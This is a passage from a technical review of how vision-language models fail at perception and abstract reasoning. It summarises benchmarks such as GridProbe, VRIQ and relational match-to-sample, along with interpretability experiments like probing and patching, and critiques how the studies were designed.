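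A false statement in a model's written reasoning can also cause an error the model would not otherwise have made. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence about the picture at the start of the reasoning of ten open models. On questions about natural scenes that the models had answered correctly on their own, the models recovered from the false sentence in 50% of cases. When the inserted sentence had no content, they still answered 94% correctly. An error in the written reasoning could therefore look the same as a misread picture, even if the vision encoder had captured the scene correctly.

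A model can even contradict itself about the same pictures. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of photographs that differed in one detail and asked separately whether the two were the same and whether they were different. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave incompatible answers on 16.5% of the easiest pairs and 37.5% of the hardest. Whether a model appears to have seen the difference can therefore depend on which answer is read.

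A stage probe avoids much of this guesswork because the researcher chooses which step to test and knows the right answer. The results still depend on how the question is worded.

### One board, four small questions

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked goals. The player can push one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may be lost. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, built a benchmark called GridProbe around this game. It has 225 levels with one to three boxes, on boards 6 to 10 cells wide, and four probes that use boards of the same kind:

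- **Recognition:** What does the marked cell contain?
- **Localization:** In which row and column is the marked cell?
- **One-step prediction:** Where is the player, and what will the next move do? It can be a walk, a push, or one of three kinds of blocked move.
- **State tracking:** Where is the player after each of 5 to 20 listed moves?

The model also has to solve the levels, either by giving the complete plan at once or by playing interactively, making up to three moves at a time and then seeing the new board. A second game, a maze, uses the same pictures and probes but has no boxes. Every question comes once with a picture and once with a text grid, and a program checks all the answers.

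Zhang and colleagues then assign each model one main bottleneck by checking three possibilities in order:

1. **Rules.** They look at one-step prediction from text. The five outcomes are equally common, so a model that never predicts a blocked move gets at most 40% right. If a model isn't clearly above 40%, its bottleneck is applying the rules, since it would still fail with perfect perception.
2. **Perception.** If the model passes the first check, they compare its scores with text and with pictures. Its bottleneck is perception if pictures significantly lower its score both on recognition or localization and in interactive play.
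3. **Planning.** Every remaining model gets this label.

### Similar failures with different causes

The table gives the Sokoban results for all seven models. "With labels" means the picture had row and column numbers printed along its border.

| Model | Localization: picture | With labels | Text | One-step prediction: text | Interactive play: picture | Text | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
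| GPT-6.1 | 89.7% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 85.3% | Planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 87.1% | 84.0% | Planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 81.0% | 5.8% | 32.4% | Perception |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 28.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | Rules |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2% | 82.9% | 24.6% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Rules |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8% | 28.7% | 24.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | Rules |
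| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8% | 13.3% | 4.2% | 20.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Rules |

**GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash** read the boards well and did about as well with pictures as with text. When GPT-6.1 had to give its complete plan at once, its success rate fell from 79% with one box to 45% with three when it was given pictures, and from 77% to 53% when it was given text. In interactive play, 131 of the two models' 140 failures ended in an unsolvable position. Planning is therefore the most likely obstacle on these boards.

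GPT-6.1 still has trouble with some pictures, however. On maze boards drawn in flat colours without grid lines, it located 43.3% of the marked cells, and printed labels raised this to 88.8%. It solved 82.0% of planning problems about stacked blocks from realistic pictures and 91.5% from text. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no such loss. Whether perception limits GPT-6.1 thus depends partly on how the puzzle is drawn, which could matter for abstract grids without visible cell borders.

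**Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking** mainly had trouble counting rows and columns. Adding the printed labels raised localization from 23.3% to 75.4% without changing the cells. Without labels, its accuracy fell from 40.4% on 6-by-6 boards to 8.8% on 12-by-12 boards, and about half of its wrong answers on the standard pictures named a cell directly next to the right one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) had similarly reported that five older models could not reliably count the rows and columns of boards for games such as chess and Go.

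These errors carried over into one-step prediction, where the model got 50.0% right from pictures and 81.0% from text. Zhang and colleagues note that the model had the player's position wrong in 78% of its wrong predictions, but it had the position wrong on 66% of all the questions. A fairer comparison, calculated from their figures, is that it predicted the outcome correctly 67% of the time when it had the position right and 41% when it had it wrong.

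**The other four open models** got the "rules" label, but three of them could apply the rules. When the prompt described the two cells ahead of the player in words, the two Qwen Instruct models and InternVL3.5-8B predicted 89 to 98% of the outcomes correctly. They could not find those two cells in a grid, even a text grid. MiniCPM-V 4.6 predicted only 22.7% correctly even with the description, so the label may be right for it.

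The Qwen Instruct models may also have scored low because they had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B, a related model without vision, got 85.7% on the same text questions when it could reason first and 22.3% when it could not. InternVL3.5-8B did reason first and still got 30.0%, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain every low score.

The recognition probe also shows that text can be harder for a model to read than a picture. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct identified 62.1% of the marked objects from pictures but 27.5% from text, where a second grid showed which cell was marked. The text score rose to 85.8% when the researchers instead put brackets around the cell in the main grid, so the two-grid format had made the question hard.

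It isn't clear whether models that perceive games better also tend to play them better. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) found a weak correlation of 0.34 between the two abilities across 13 models and concluded that they are largely independent. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.75.

### How one bottleneck hides another

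Reading the board correctly helps a model little if it can rarely find a plan. Suppose a model misreads half of the boards and never solves those. If it can find a plan for 10% of the boards it reads correctly, perfect perception would raise its score from 5% to 10%. If it can find a plan for 80%, the same improvement in perception would raise its score from 40% to 80%.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking shows this effect across the two games and two ways of playing.

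| Game | Text | Picture | Gap in points | Share of the text score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, complete plan at once | 8.9% | 1.3% | 7.6 | 85% |
| Sokoban, interactive | 32.4% | 5.8% | 26.6 | 82% |
| Maze, complete plan at once | 48.9% | 13.8% | 35.1 | 72% |
| Maze, interactive | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 | 45% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the gap grows from 7.6 to 37.7 points when planning is easier, but this compares the first and last rows, which differ in both the game and the way of playing. Switching from Sokoban to the maze widens the gap from 7.6 to 35.1 points when the model gives its complete plan at once, and from 26.6 to 37.7 points in interactive play.

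The loss, though, shrinks from 85% to 45% as a share of the text score. Misreading the board probably also does less harm in easier games. A player in a maze can undo any move, and interactive play shows the board again after at most three moves, so a model that has walked into a wall can try again. The gap in points therefore doesn't directly measure how badly a model sees.

GridProbe's labels can also miss a perception problem. InternVL3.5-8B solved at most 5.3% of Sokoban levels in any condition, so bad perception could lower its score there only slightly. In the interactive maze, it solved 65.8% from text and 8.9% from pictures, the largest gap of the seven models. GridProbe still gave it the "rules" label for the maze, because the procedure checks rules first and the model did poorly on one-step prediction. Better perception would still very likely help it on mazes.

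Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, describe the relationship between the stages with a simple approximation:

answer quality ≈ min(seeing, thinking) × use

"Use" is how reliably the answer follows what the model perceived. The formula takes the smaller of the other two values, so improving the stronger stage doesn't help. This is stricter than the arithmetic above, where better planning would always help somewhat.

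Their results with Qwen3-VL-8B mostly fit the idea. From a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, they selected the ones where the model had failed to mark the object correctly. More visual tokens raised its accuracy on these from 49.0% to 77.6%, while step-by-step reasoning left it at 48.3%. On geometry problems that the model had failed even when they were given as text, step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 32.3% to 68.2%, while more visual tokens gave 34.1%.

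If a model can seldom find the rules of hard ARC puzzles even when the grids are given as text, its scores on the text and image versions will be close no matter how badly it reads the images. A small gap on hard puzzles is therefore weak evidence of good perception, and measuring perception requires easier puzzles or separate probes.

### Training as a test of the diagnosis

If GridProbe has found the right bottleneck, only practice at that step should improve a model's play. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions about reading boards. The questions asked for the position and contents of a marked cell, the contents of a given position, or a transcription of the board. None involved moves, rules or planning. They updated only the vision encoder and the connector, so any improvement had to come from better visual tokens.

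| Task | Picture, before | Picture, after | Text, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 23.3% | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| One-step prediction | 50.0% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| State tracking | 43.1% | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| Sokoban, complete plan at once | 1.3% | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Sokoban, interactive | 5.8% | 20.4% | 32.4% |
| Maze, complete plan at once | 13.8% | 67.1% | 48.9% |

The model improved on mazes even though the training included none. It also improved in interactive Sokoban, but still did worse with pictures than with text. About 155 of its 225 games ended in an unsolvable position both before and after training, so planning had become the main limit. Printing row and column labels on the pictures raised interactive success to 18.7% without training, close to the 20.4% after training, so counting rows and columns was evidently a large part of the problem.

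Extra practice with these pictures doesn't explain the gains by itself. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the same parts of the model on 20,000 solved levels, the model located 2.9% of the cells and solved 11.1% of the mazes, no better than before.

For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which had the "rules" label, training on the board-reading questions raised localization from 11.2% to 100%. One-step prediction from pictures stayed at 20.7%, and the model still solved almost no levels. Training on one-step prediction as well raised that score to 84.3%, but the model tracked the player's final position correctly in only 1.5% of cases and solved no levels. Fixing one step had revealed a failure in the next. The comparison between the two Qwen models isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers changed the Instruct version's language model and connector but not its encoder. Still, the Instruct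 model's perfect localization score leaves little doubt that it had learned to read the boards.

A further test used Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model from another company. GridProbe's criteria predicted that learning to read boards would not help it solve levels. Localization rose from 16.7% to 92.1%, and interactive success went from 0.9% to 1.8%. The prediction was correct but fairly safe, because the model solved just 3.1% of the levels even when given them as text.

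The training improved the model's results on some new pictures and worsened them on others. On mazes from another generator, drawn with familiar tiles, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's success rose from 10.7% to 64.0%, about the same as when it was given the mazes as text. With tiles unseen in training, success rose only from 8.0% to 16.7%. It fell from 49.3% to 17.5% on mazes drawn by different software, and the model's score on MMStar, a general test of questions about pictures, fell from 73.2% to 56.0%. The experiment is strong evidence about what limited the model on these boards, but the training was too narrow to be a practical remedy.

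### Probes for different perceptual skills

Grid games test few perceptual skills beyond recognising objects and locating cells. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) covers a wider range with 1,500 puzzles of five types: completing sequences, completing matrices, finding the odd one out, rotating figures, and visualising solids. Each type has 200 abstract puzzles and 100 "natural" ones, which use everyday objects but require the same kind of logic.

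The published averages for the 14 models are 27.5% on the abstract puzzles and 42.5% on the natural ones, while people scored 90.4% and 98.2%. One of the models, o3, could crop, enlarge and rotate the pictures and run Python code, and it scored 50.2% and 85.0%. The other 13 averaged 25.8% and 39.3%. Guessing gives about 25%, so most of these models could hardly solve the abstract puzzles. The models tested are older than the frontier models of late 2026.

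Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues take the higher scores on natural puzzles as evidence that poor perception causes many of the errors on abstract ones. That is possible, but the natural puzzles aren't redrawn versions of the abstract ones. One natural sequence shows a frog egg, a tadpole, and a tadpole with legs, and the next picture should be an adult frog. A model could choose the frog from general knowledge without working out a visual rule.

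The probes provide more direct evidence. For each puzzle, people wrote simple questions about the picture, such as how many red circles it shows, and a reasoning question in text that gives the relevant facts and the rule and asks for the result. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used these to analyse failures by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen2.5-VL models. The average failure rate was 73.8% for questions about number, 67.5% for depth, 60.2% for shape, 58.2% for position and 31.4% for colour. The higher failure rate for position than for colour fits other tests, where models more often recognise a property than locate it.

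On average, 56% of the failed puzzles involved a perception error alone, 43% involved both perception and reasoning errors, and about 1% involved a reasoning error alone. The models therefore failed the reasoning question for about 44% of these puzzles, even though that question stated the facts in words and had no picture to misread. These figures don't support Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that models reliably apply the right logic once they perceive the picture correctly.

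The counting method also makes reasoning-only errors rare. A wrong answer counts as a reasoning-only error only if the model answers every perception question about that puzzle correctly. If a puzzle had four such questions and the model got each right half the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right about 6% of the time. Even a model that reasoned very badly would then have few reasoning-only errors.

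The reasoning question may also underestimate reasoning problems. It states the rule, so it tests whether the model can apply a rule but not whether it can find one. A "perception-only" failure could involve a puzzle whose rule the model would have missed even with perfect perception. The sample seems small, since the reported percentages match 55 failures per model. A later version of the paper omits the probes and this split.

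### Correcting the description of a diagram

Physics and geometry diagrams resemble abstract pictures in that a small detail can change the answer, but solving the problems also requires subject knowledge. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on such problems. The models saw each problem with its diagram, a caption they had written, or a caption written by a person. Among the problems a model failed with the diagram, the researchers measured how many it solved with the human caption.

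The share ranged from 7% to 61% in physics and from 33% to 58% in geometry, so many failures disappeared when the model had an accurate description, but many others remained.

These shares may overstate the benefit of better perception, because they leave out problems that a model solved from the diagram but failed with the caption. In geometry, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 54% of its earlier failures when given human captions, yet its overall score rose only from 65.0% to 67.0%. Solving those failures should have added about 19 points, so it must have lost about 17 points on problems it had previously solved. These estimates are approximate because the figures combine two benchmarks. The model scored higher with its own captions (71.4%) than with the human ones. Running the same problems twice with the diagram would show how much of the change was due to chance.

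Human captions helped much more on easier problems. Averaged over the five models, they raised the score from 46.9% to 73.2% on Geometry3K, a set of school-level problems, but only from 32.1% to 32.4% on Olympiad problems. Hard reasoning could be masking a perception problem here, as it did in Sokoban. But the models solved 28.9% of the Olympiad problems from the question alone, so many of the diagrams may have contained little that the question didn't already state.

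Two choices in the study make the results harder to interpret. Jaiswal and colleagues count identifying the scientific principle in a diagram as perception, so a human caption could include part of what others would call reasoning. They also used GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, to judge the answers and captions. Its agreement with human judges was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but it could still make systematic errors.

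### Seeing the answer without using it

A model can pass a perception probe and a reasoning probe and still fail the complete question. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls this a "process failure", which is close to what Weng and colleagues call a failure of integration.

Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on edited pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with the wrong number of legs. They asked it to count the legs and, separately, to draw a box around each one. Across 332 such counting questions, it drew the right number of boxes for 28.6%, gave the right count for 4.2%, and got both right for 2.1%. So for roughly a quarter of the questions, the boxes matched the true number but the answer did not. When a sentence stated the number, the model answered every question correctly, so it could perform the final step.

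The model probably relied on what it had learned about pigs. In ordinary photographs, its answers usually followed its boxes, and supplying its own boxes before asking for the count helped when the boxes were right. This failure should be less common with abstract shapes, which seldom have a familiar answer that could override what a model detects in the picture.

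## What happens inside the models

A stage probe can show that a model misplaces a cell, but not where inside the model the error arises. The encoder may never have recorded the cell's position, or may have recorded it in a form that the connector and language model don't preserve. The position may also reach the layers that produce the answer but have too little effect there. Researchers distinguish these cases by measuring and changing the vectors inside a model. They can do this only with open models, so the detailed evidence provides little direct information about the frontier models of late 2026.

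### How researchers look inside

The language model is a stack of layers, often about 30, and each layer updates the vector of every token. Layers do this partly through attention heads, which copy information between tokens. For example, a head might copy the colour of a square from its visual tokens to the last word of the question, where the model starts its answer.

A *linear probe* tests what information a vector contains. Researchers collect vectors h from many pictures and fit a simple formula, y = Wh + b, that predicts a property such as "left" or "right". If the formula also works on new pictures, the vectors contain information about the property, but the model may not use it, as *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) stresses. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a probe of the average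 over all patches can miss information that the separate patches contain.

*Similarity analysis* compares a layer's vectors for different pictures. If two pictures with the same pattern get more similar vectors than two pictures with the same objects, the layer groups pictures more by pattern than by objects.

*Patching* tests whether a vector inside the model affects its answer. Researchers run the model on two pictures and copy one vector from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to match the second picture, the vector carried information that the model uses. A cruder method removes an attention head by setting its output to zero. *Attention knockout* blocks the attention links between two groups of tokens, such as those of a video and those of a question about it.

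### What the encoder keeps

In Grid2Matrix, probes recovered far more information from the encoders of two open models than the complete models could output. Zhang and colleagues call this gap "digital agnosia", after a condition in which people with intact eyesight can't recognise what they see.

The probe had an advantage, however, because its design supplied the positions. It arranged the encoder's vectors in a two-dimensional map, stretched the map to the size of the grid, and read off a colour at each point. The complete model receives one long sequence of tokens and has to track its position as it generates the grid. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder kept the colours, but not that it recorded their positions in a form the language model can use.

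The errors look like failures to keep track of position in the grid. In both open models, accuracy generally fell towards the right and the bottom of the grid, and on 12-by-12 grids GPT-5-mini stayed fairly accurate only near the top left corner. Using ten colours instead of three made the probe less accurate but the complete model more accurate. On 6-by-6 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 82.2% of cells, even though a random guess was less likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied colours act as landmarks.

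A larger language model also helps. Qwen3-VL-32B has the same kind of encoder as the 8-billion-parameter version, but it got 62.4% of cells right on 12-by-12 grids, while the smaller model got 35.0%. Many of the smaller model's errors must therefore arise after the encoder. Closed models did better but still failed on larger grids. GPT-5.2 copied 94.3% of the 12-by-12 grids perfectly, and Gemini 3 Pro copied all of them. At 20 by 20, Gemini 3 Pro copied 47.3% perfectly and GPT-5.2 copied none. Many ARC grids are between 12 by 12 and 20 by 20.

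The encoder loses detail on very dense grids. At 64 by 64, which is denser than any ARC grid, the probe got only 54.8% of cells right for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its errors clustered in the same parts of the picture at every grid size.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) also conclude from tests with natural pictures that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. They used six tasks that depend on visual detail, such as finding which of four points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another. The complete models often scored at chance, although their encoders captured the information the tasks required. Probing the visual vectors at every layer of the language model gave about the same accuracy as probing the encoder, so the information was not lost in the language model. Tuning the prompt helped only somewhat.

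There is also evidence that the encoder contributes to the problem. Alam and colleagues replaced the usual CLIP-style encoders with ones trained differently, added two-dimensional position encodings, and reported better spatial reasoning on several benchmarks. These changes should have made little difference if the original encoders had already supplied all the spatial information in usable form. However, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* describes the gains as real but partial, and the review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) says that such changes leave the deficit in place.

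*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) makes the stronger claim that spatial relations are hard to decode at every layer of CLIP. Its probes did worse on them than a baseline that used only the words, while colour became decodable in the last two layers. But the main probes used CLIP's end-of-text token, which summarises a caption. Most vision-language models discard the text encoder that produces this token and keep only the image encoder. The result is consistent with the shortage of spatial words in training captions, but it doesn't show that the image encoder loses spatial relations.

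On balance, the encoders of recent open models seem to keep the colours and rough layout of a moderately crowded picture, but the language model often uses this information poorly. It is hard to tell whether encoded information is usable, because a trained probe can extract information that the language model never learned to use. This mismatch may be why both remedies work. A larger language model makes better use of the same tokens, and the GridProbe training improved play by changing only the encoder and connector.

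### Why several objects are harder than one

Suppose a model represented a picture by adding up one vector for each feature in it. A red square and a blue circle would give

red + square + blue + circle

and a blue square and a red circle would give exactly the same sum. The model would know which colours and shapes were present but not which belonged together. This is the *binding problem*. The example is simplified, but *Discarded or Unreachable?* cites work showing that models such as CLIP combine concepts in a nearly additive way.

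A model could avoid the problem by having a separate vector for every combination of colour and shape, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 vectors instead of 20. The model would also have to learn about purple stars separately from other purple things and other stars. Shared features generalise better, but they interfere with one another when several objects are in view.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, took this account from psychology. People who see a picture too briefly to attend to each object sometimes report a red square when the picture showed a green square and a red circle. The researchers looked for similar errors in GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

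In one test, the models had to say whether a picture contained a certain target. They were always right when the target was a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them, so a crowded picture was not an obstacle by itself. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, it shared its color or shape with every other object. Accuracy was then about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added.

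In another test, the models listed all the shapes in each picture. Campbell and colleagues counted each picture's "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features can report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made the most errors on the pictures with the most triplets.

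Counting fits the account less well. Accuracy fell sharply from six objects upwards and was lowest when all the objects were identical. Swapping features between identical red circles changes nothing, so the models can't have miscounted them by binding a colour to the wrong shape. They must have had trouble keeping the circles separate, which is a related but more basic problem.

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether interference explains reasoning failures. They used a version of relational match-to-sample in which the correct answer was the pair that shared both of the sample pair's relations, such as "same shape, different colour". The models saw either all the pairs in one picture or each pair in its own picture.

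| Model | Puzzle, one picture | Puzzle, separate pictures | All features listed correctly, one picture | Separate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Splitting the picture improved both GPT-4V's reading of it and its answers, as the binding account predicts. Gemini did not fit this account, because it listed every feature correctly from a single picture and still solved barely more puzzles than guessing would. Campbell and colleagues suggest that difficulty with several objects may explain poor results on visual analogies, but Gemini's main difficulty was evidently something else.

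A later paper, *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for interference in the vectors themselves. It extracted directions that represent concepts such as "red" from open Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models. Moving a model's vectors along one of these directions could make the model report a red flower as blue. Particular errors occurred more often when two concepts' directions overlapped more.

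### Positions as labels

The sum of features is ambiguous only if everything ends up in one vector. A vision-language model passes on many visual tokens from different parts of the picture, so it could distinguish two objects by their positions. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) therefore proposes measuring binding separately in an encoder's single summary token and in its full set of patch tokens.

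*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses the positions of objects to identify them. The model saw several coloured shapes and had to complete a caption that named all but one. Around layers 19 and 20, the vector of the caption's last token reflected where the unnamed shape was, whatever it looked like. From about layer 23, the vector reflected its colour and shape. The model thus seems to work out a position first and then look up what is there.

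Patching supported this. Heads in layers 18 to 21 computed the position, and heads in layers 21 to 27 fetched the features. In a related task with four objects, Assouel and colleagues swapped the position signals of two objects without changing their appearance. The model then reported the other object's colour, with an effectiveness of 93 to 99% depending on the pair.

These position signals were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes, which is also when models make more binding errors. To test whether the weak signals cause the errors, the researchers replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average vector from pictures where the target was in the same position but the objects were more distinct from each other.

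| Objects in view | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the loss. It also gave the model the position of the missing object, which is a large part of the task. The model still failed 30% of the time with 16 objects, which suggests that it also has trouble retrieving the right features, although an averaged vector may be an imperfect substitute. Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the signal, and they tested only one model.

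Cui and colleagues traced the source of the position signals in five open models. In pictures of three squares, they exchanged the visual tokens of the left and right squares with those from another picture, which didn't reliably change the answer. When they also exchanged the strips of background around the squares, the model named the square on the wrong side. The language model therefore relies on the layout information in the background tokens.

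Removing the layout signal from the visual tokens reduced accuracy substantially. Accuracy still stayed above the 33% expected from guessing, because the language model rebuilt some of the order in its middle layers.

Their last experiment is the best evidence that models can encode a spatial relation and fail to use it. On photographs, they strengthened the layout signal by adding the directions found by their probes to every visual token. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on questions such as "left or right" rose from 60% to 82%, and Gemma-3-4B's from 53% to 72%. Adding random directions gave only 65% and 57%. The researchers chose the strength separately for each picture, which inflates these figures, but the gains persisted when they chose it using other pictures. Since the intervention used no information about where the objects were in each photograph, the layout must already have been in the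 tokens.

Attending to the wrong part of a picture may explain some errors, but a model can also attend to the right part and still answer incorrectly, as Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing but Not Believing*. They kept the regions that the deep layers attend to and masked other parts of the picture, which raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training. This gain would be unlikely if the deep layers usually attended to the wrong regions. *The Illusion of Replacement* describes a small add-on that rescales the output of attention heads and recovers part of the spatial deficit. In both cases the model had useful information but gave it too little weight.

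### Matching by relation or by object

Solving an abstract puzzle requires locating objects and comparing the patterns they form. Minegishi and colleagues studied the comparison in October 2026 with a task called relational match-to-sample. The model chooses between new shapes that follow the samples' pattern of colours and sizes and familiar shapes that follow a different pattern. It sees each of the 729 trials twice, with the option order swapped, so always answering "A" scores 50%.

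The score is the share of relational choices, so it measures preference rather than accuracy. A score of 30% shows a clear preference for familiar objects, while 50% may mean that the model has no preference.

| Model | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
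| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100% | 98.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | 49.5% | 46.1% |

Larger models chose the relation more often, much as older children do. In InternVL3, the smallest models had no preference, the 8-billion-parameter model preferred objects, and the largest always chose the relation.

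Chain-of-thought reasoning moved GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Gemma models strongly towards the relation. Minegishi and colleagues say that it helped in every family, but in their own figures the five Qwen3.5 models changed by only −4.0 to +4.8 points.

Models usually favored the relation more when pictures contained more objects. With 20 objects per picture instead of two, InternVL3-14B's rate rose from 10% to 83% and Gemma-4-E4B's from 53% to 80%. The additional objects repeat parts of the same pattern, so the pattern stands out more and misreading one object matters less. This explains why the rates rose, although one might expect them to fall based on the binding account.

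**Visual noise.** Small random changes to each object's colour and size made models choose the relation less often. With the strongest noise, Gemma-4-E4B's rate fell from about 75% to 50%, and Gemma-4-26B's fell from about 100% to 92%. Strong colour noise can make a green object look yellow, so it sometimes damages the pattern itself. But Gemma-4-E4B's rate still fell from 78% to 69% in a separate test that changed only the sizes and kept every object recognisably small, medium or large.

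The noise results suggest that perception influences the preference, since a model is less likely to choose a pattern it can't read clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5's results also suggest this. It chose the relation 99% of the time when only the sizes varied and 63% when only the colours did. Judging from its overall score, it chose it only about a third of the time when both varied.

The scores are perfect partly because the patterns are simple. When the samples shared only their number of objects, from two to five, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relation 99.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% and GPT-5.4 82.5%.

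### Two competing circuits?

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the source of the choice in the open models by comparing the vectors of the two samples and the two options at each layer. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the samples were closer to the option with familiar objects in the early layers and to the option with the same pattern in the later layers. The switch happened about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model, but never happened in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The researchers conclude that an early "object circuit" competes with a late "relational circuit", and that the stronger one determines a direct answer.

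The measure itself causes some of this competition. Each score is a correlation over the six pairs that four pictures form, and the two ideal patterns have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. If a layer's object score is 0.8, its relation score can't exceed about 0.12. But the measure doesn't force the object score to come first.

Patching gives more direct evidence. In Gemma-4-26B, the researchers took a trial in which the relational option was A and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a trial in which the relational option was B. Most heads had almost no effect, but one in layer 28 of 30 strongly supported the relational answer, and one in layer 12 supported the object answer. In five further models from three families, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

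Removing heads also reduced how often Gemma-4-26B chose the relation, to 86.7% without its strongest relational head and 50% without the top three. If an object circuit had been competing all along, removing the top three should have pushed the score well below 50%. Qwen3.5-0.8B also showed no preference for objects, despite high object scores in every layer. The object circuit therefore doesn't seem to determine the choice by itself.

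A simpler explanation for the effect of the late heads is that they may only carry the decision "A" or "B" to the output, after other parts of the model have compared the patterns. Patching between trials with different correct letters would identify such heads, and removing them would reduce the model's accuracy to chance. Repeating the test with trials that have different patterns but the same correct letter could help settle this.

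An experiment on ARC-AGI-1 is somewhat at odds with the simpler explanation, because its answers are grids rather than letters. Minegishi and colleagues gave two Gemma-4 models pictures of 66 and 80 ARC tasks and measured the share of correct cells. In both models, removing the three strongest relational heads lowered this share more than removing three random heads did. The relational heads therefore help with ARC, though not necessarily by comparing relations. Random heads are a weak control, since most have little effect on anything. The protocol also lists a run without the strongest object heads, which would be a better control, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

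With the same three heads removed, Gemma-4-26B went back to 100% when it could use chain of thought. In the published examples, models name the shared pattern and then check each option against it. Once the pattern is in words, the model can apparently compare text with text and no longer needs the heads that mattered for direct answers. So even a complete account of the two circuits would explain only how models answer without reasoning first, which isn't how people normally use frontier models on hard puzzles.

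### Spatial, causal and temporal information in video

Less is known about how models process order in time. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, September 2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The models saw 16 frames from each of 100 videos, along with pairs of Italian sentences that differed in one detail. In a spatial pair, a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. In a causal pair, she is upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise. In a temporal pair, she hands someone a pizza right after cutting it or before. There were 1,600 pairs of each kind.

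The researchers used attention knockout to find out where information from the video enters the text. Blocking the links from the video to the whole prompt, which includes both sentences, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 11.8 points on spatial items and 15.5 on causal ones. Blocking the links to the instruction or to the answer changed these scores by less than a point. Most of the visual information therefore enters the text tokens while the models process the two sentences, and the models use those tokens later. Nouns were especially important. Verbs depended more on the video for temporal items than for spatial or causal ones.

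The models' preference for the correct sentence also seemed to develop differently across layers on temporal items. On spatial and causal items, the models showed no clear preference in the early layers and favoured the correct sentence from about layer 22. On temporal items, this preference weakened in the late layers, and final accuracy was 43% for Qwen2.5-VL and 44% for LLaVA-OneVision, below the 50% expected from guessing.

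Testa and colleagues attribute this partly to difficulty following a sequence of frames and partly to a bias towards certain time words. The table breaks down accuracy by which time word appears in the correct sentence.

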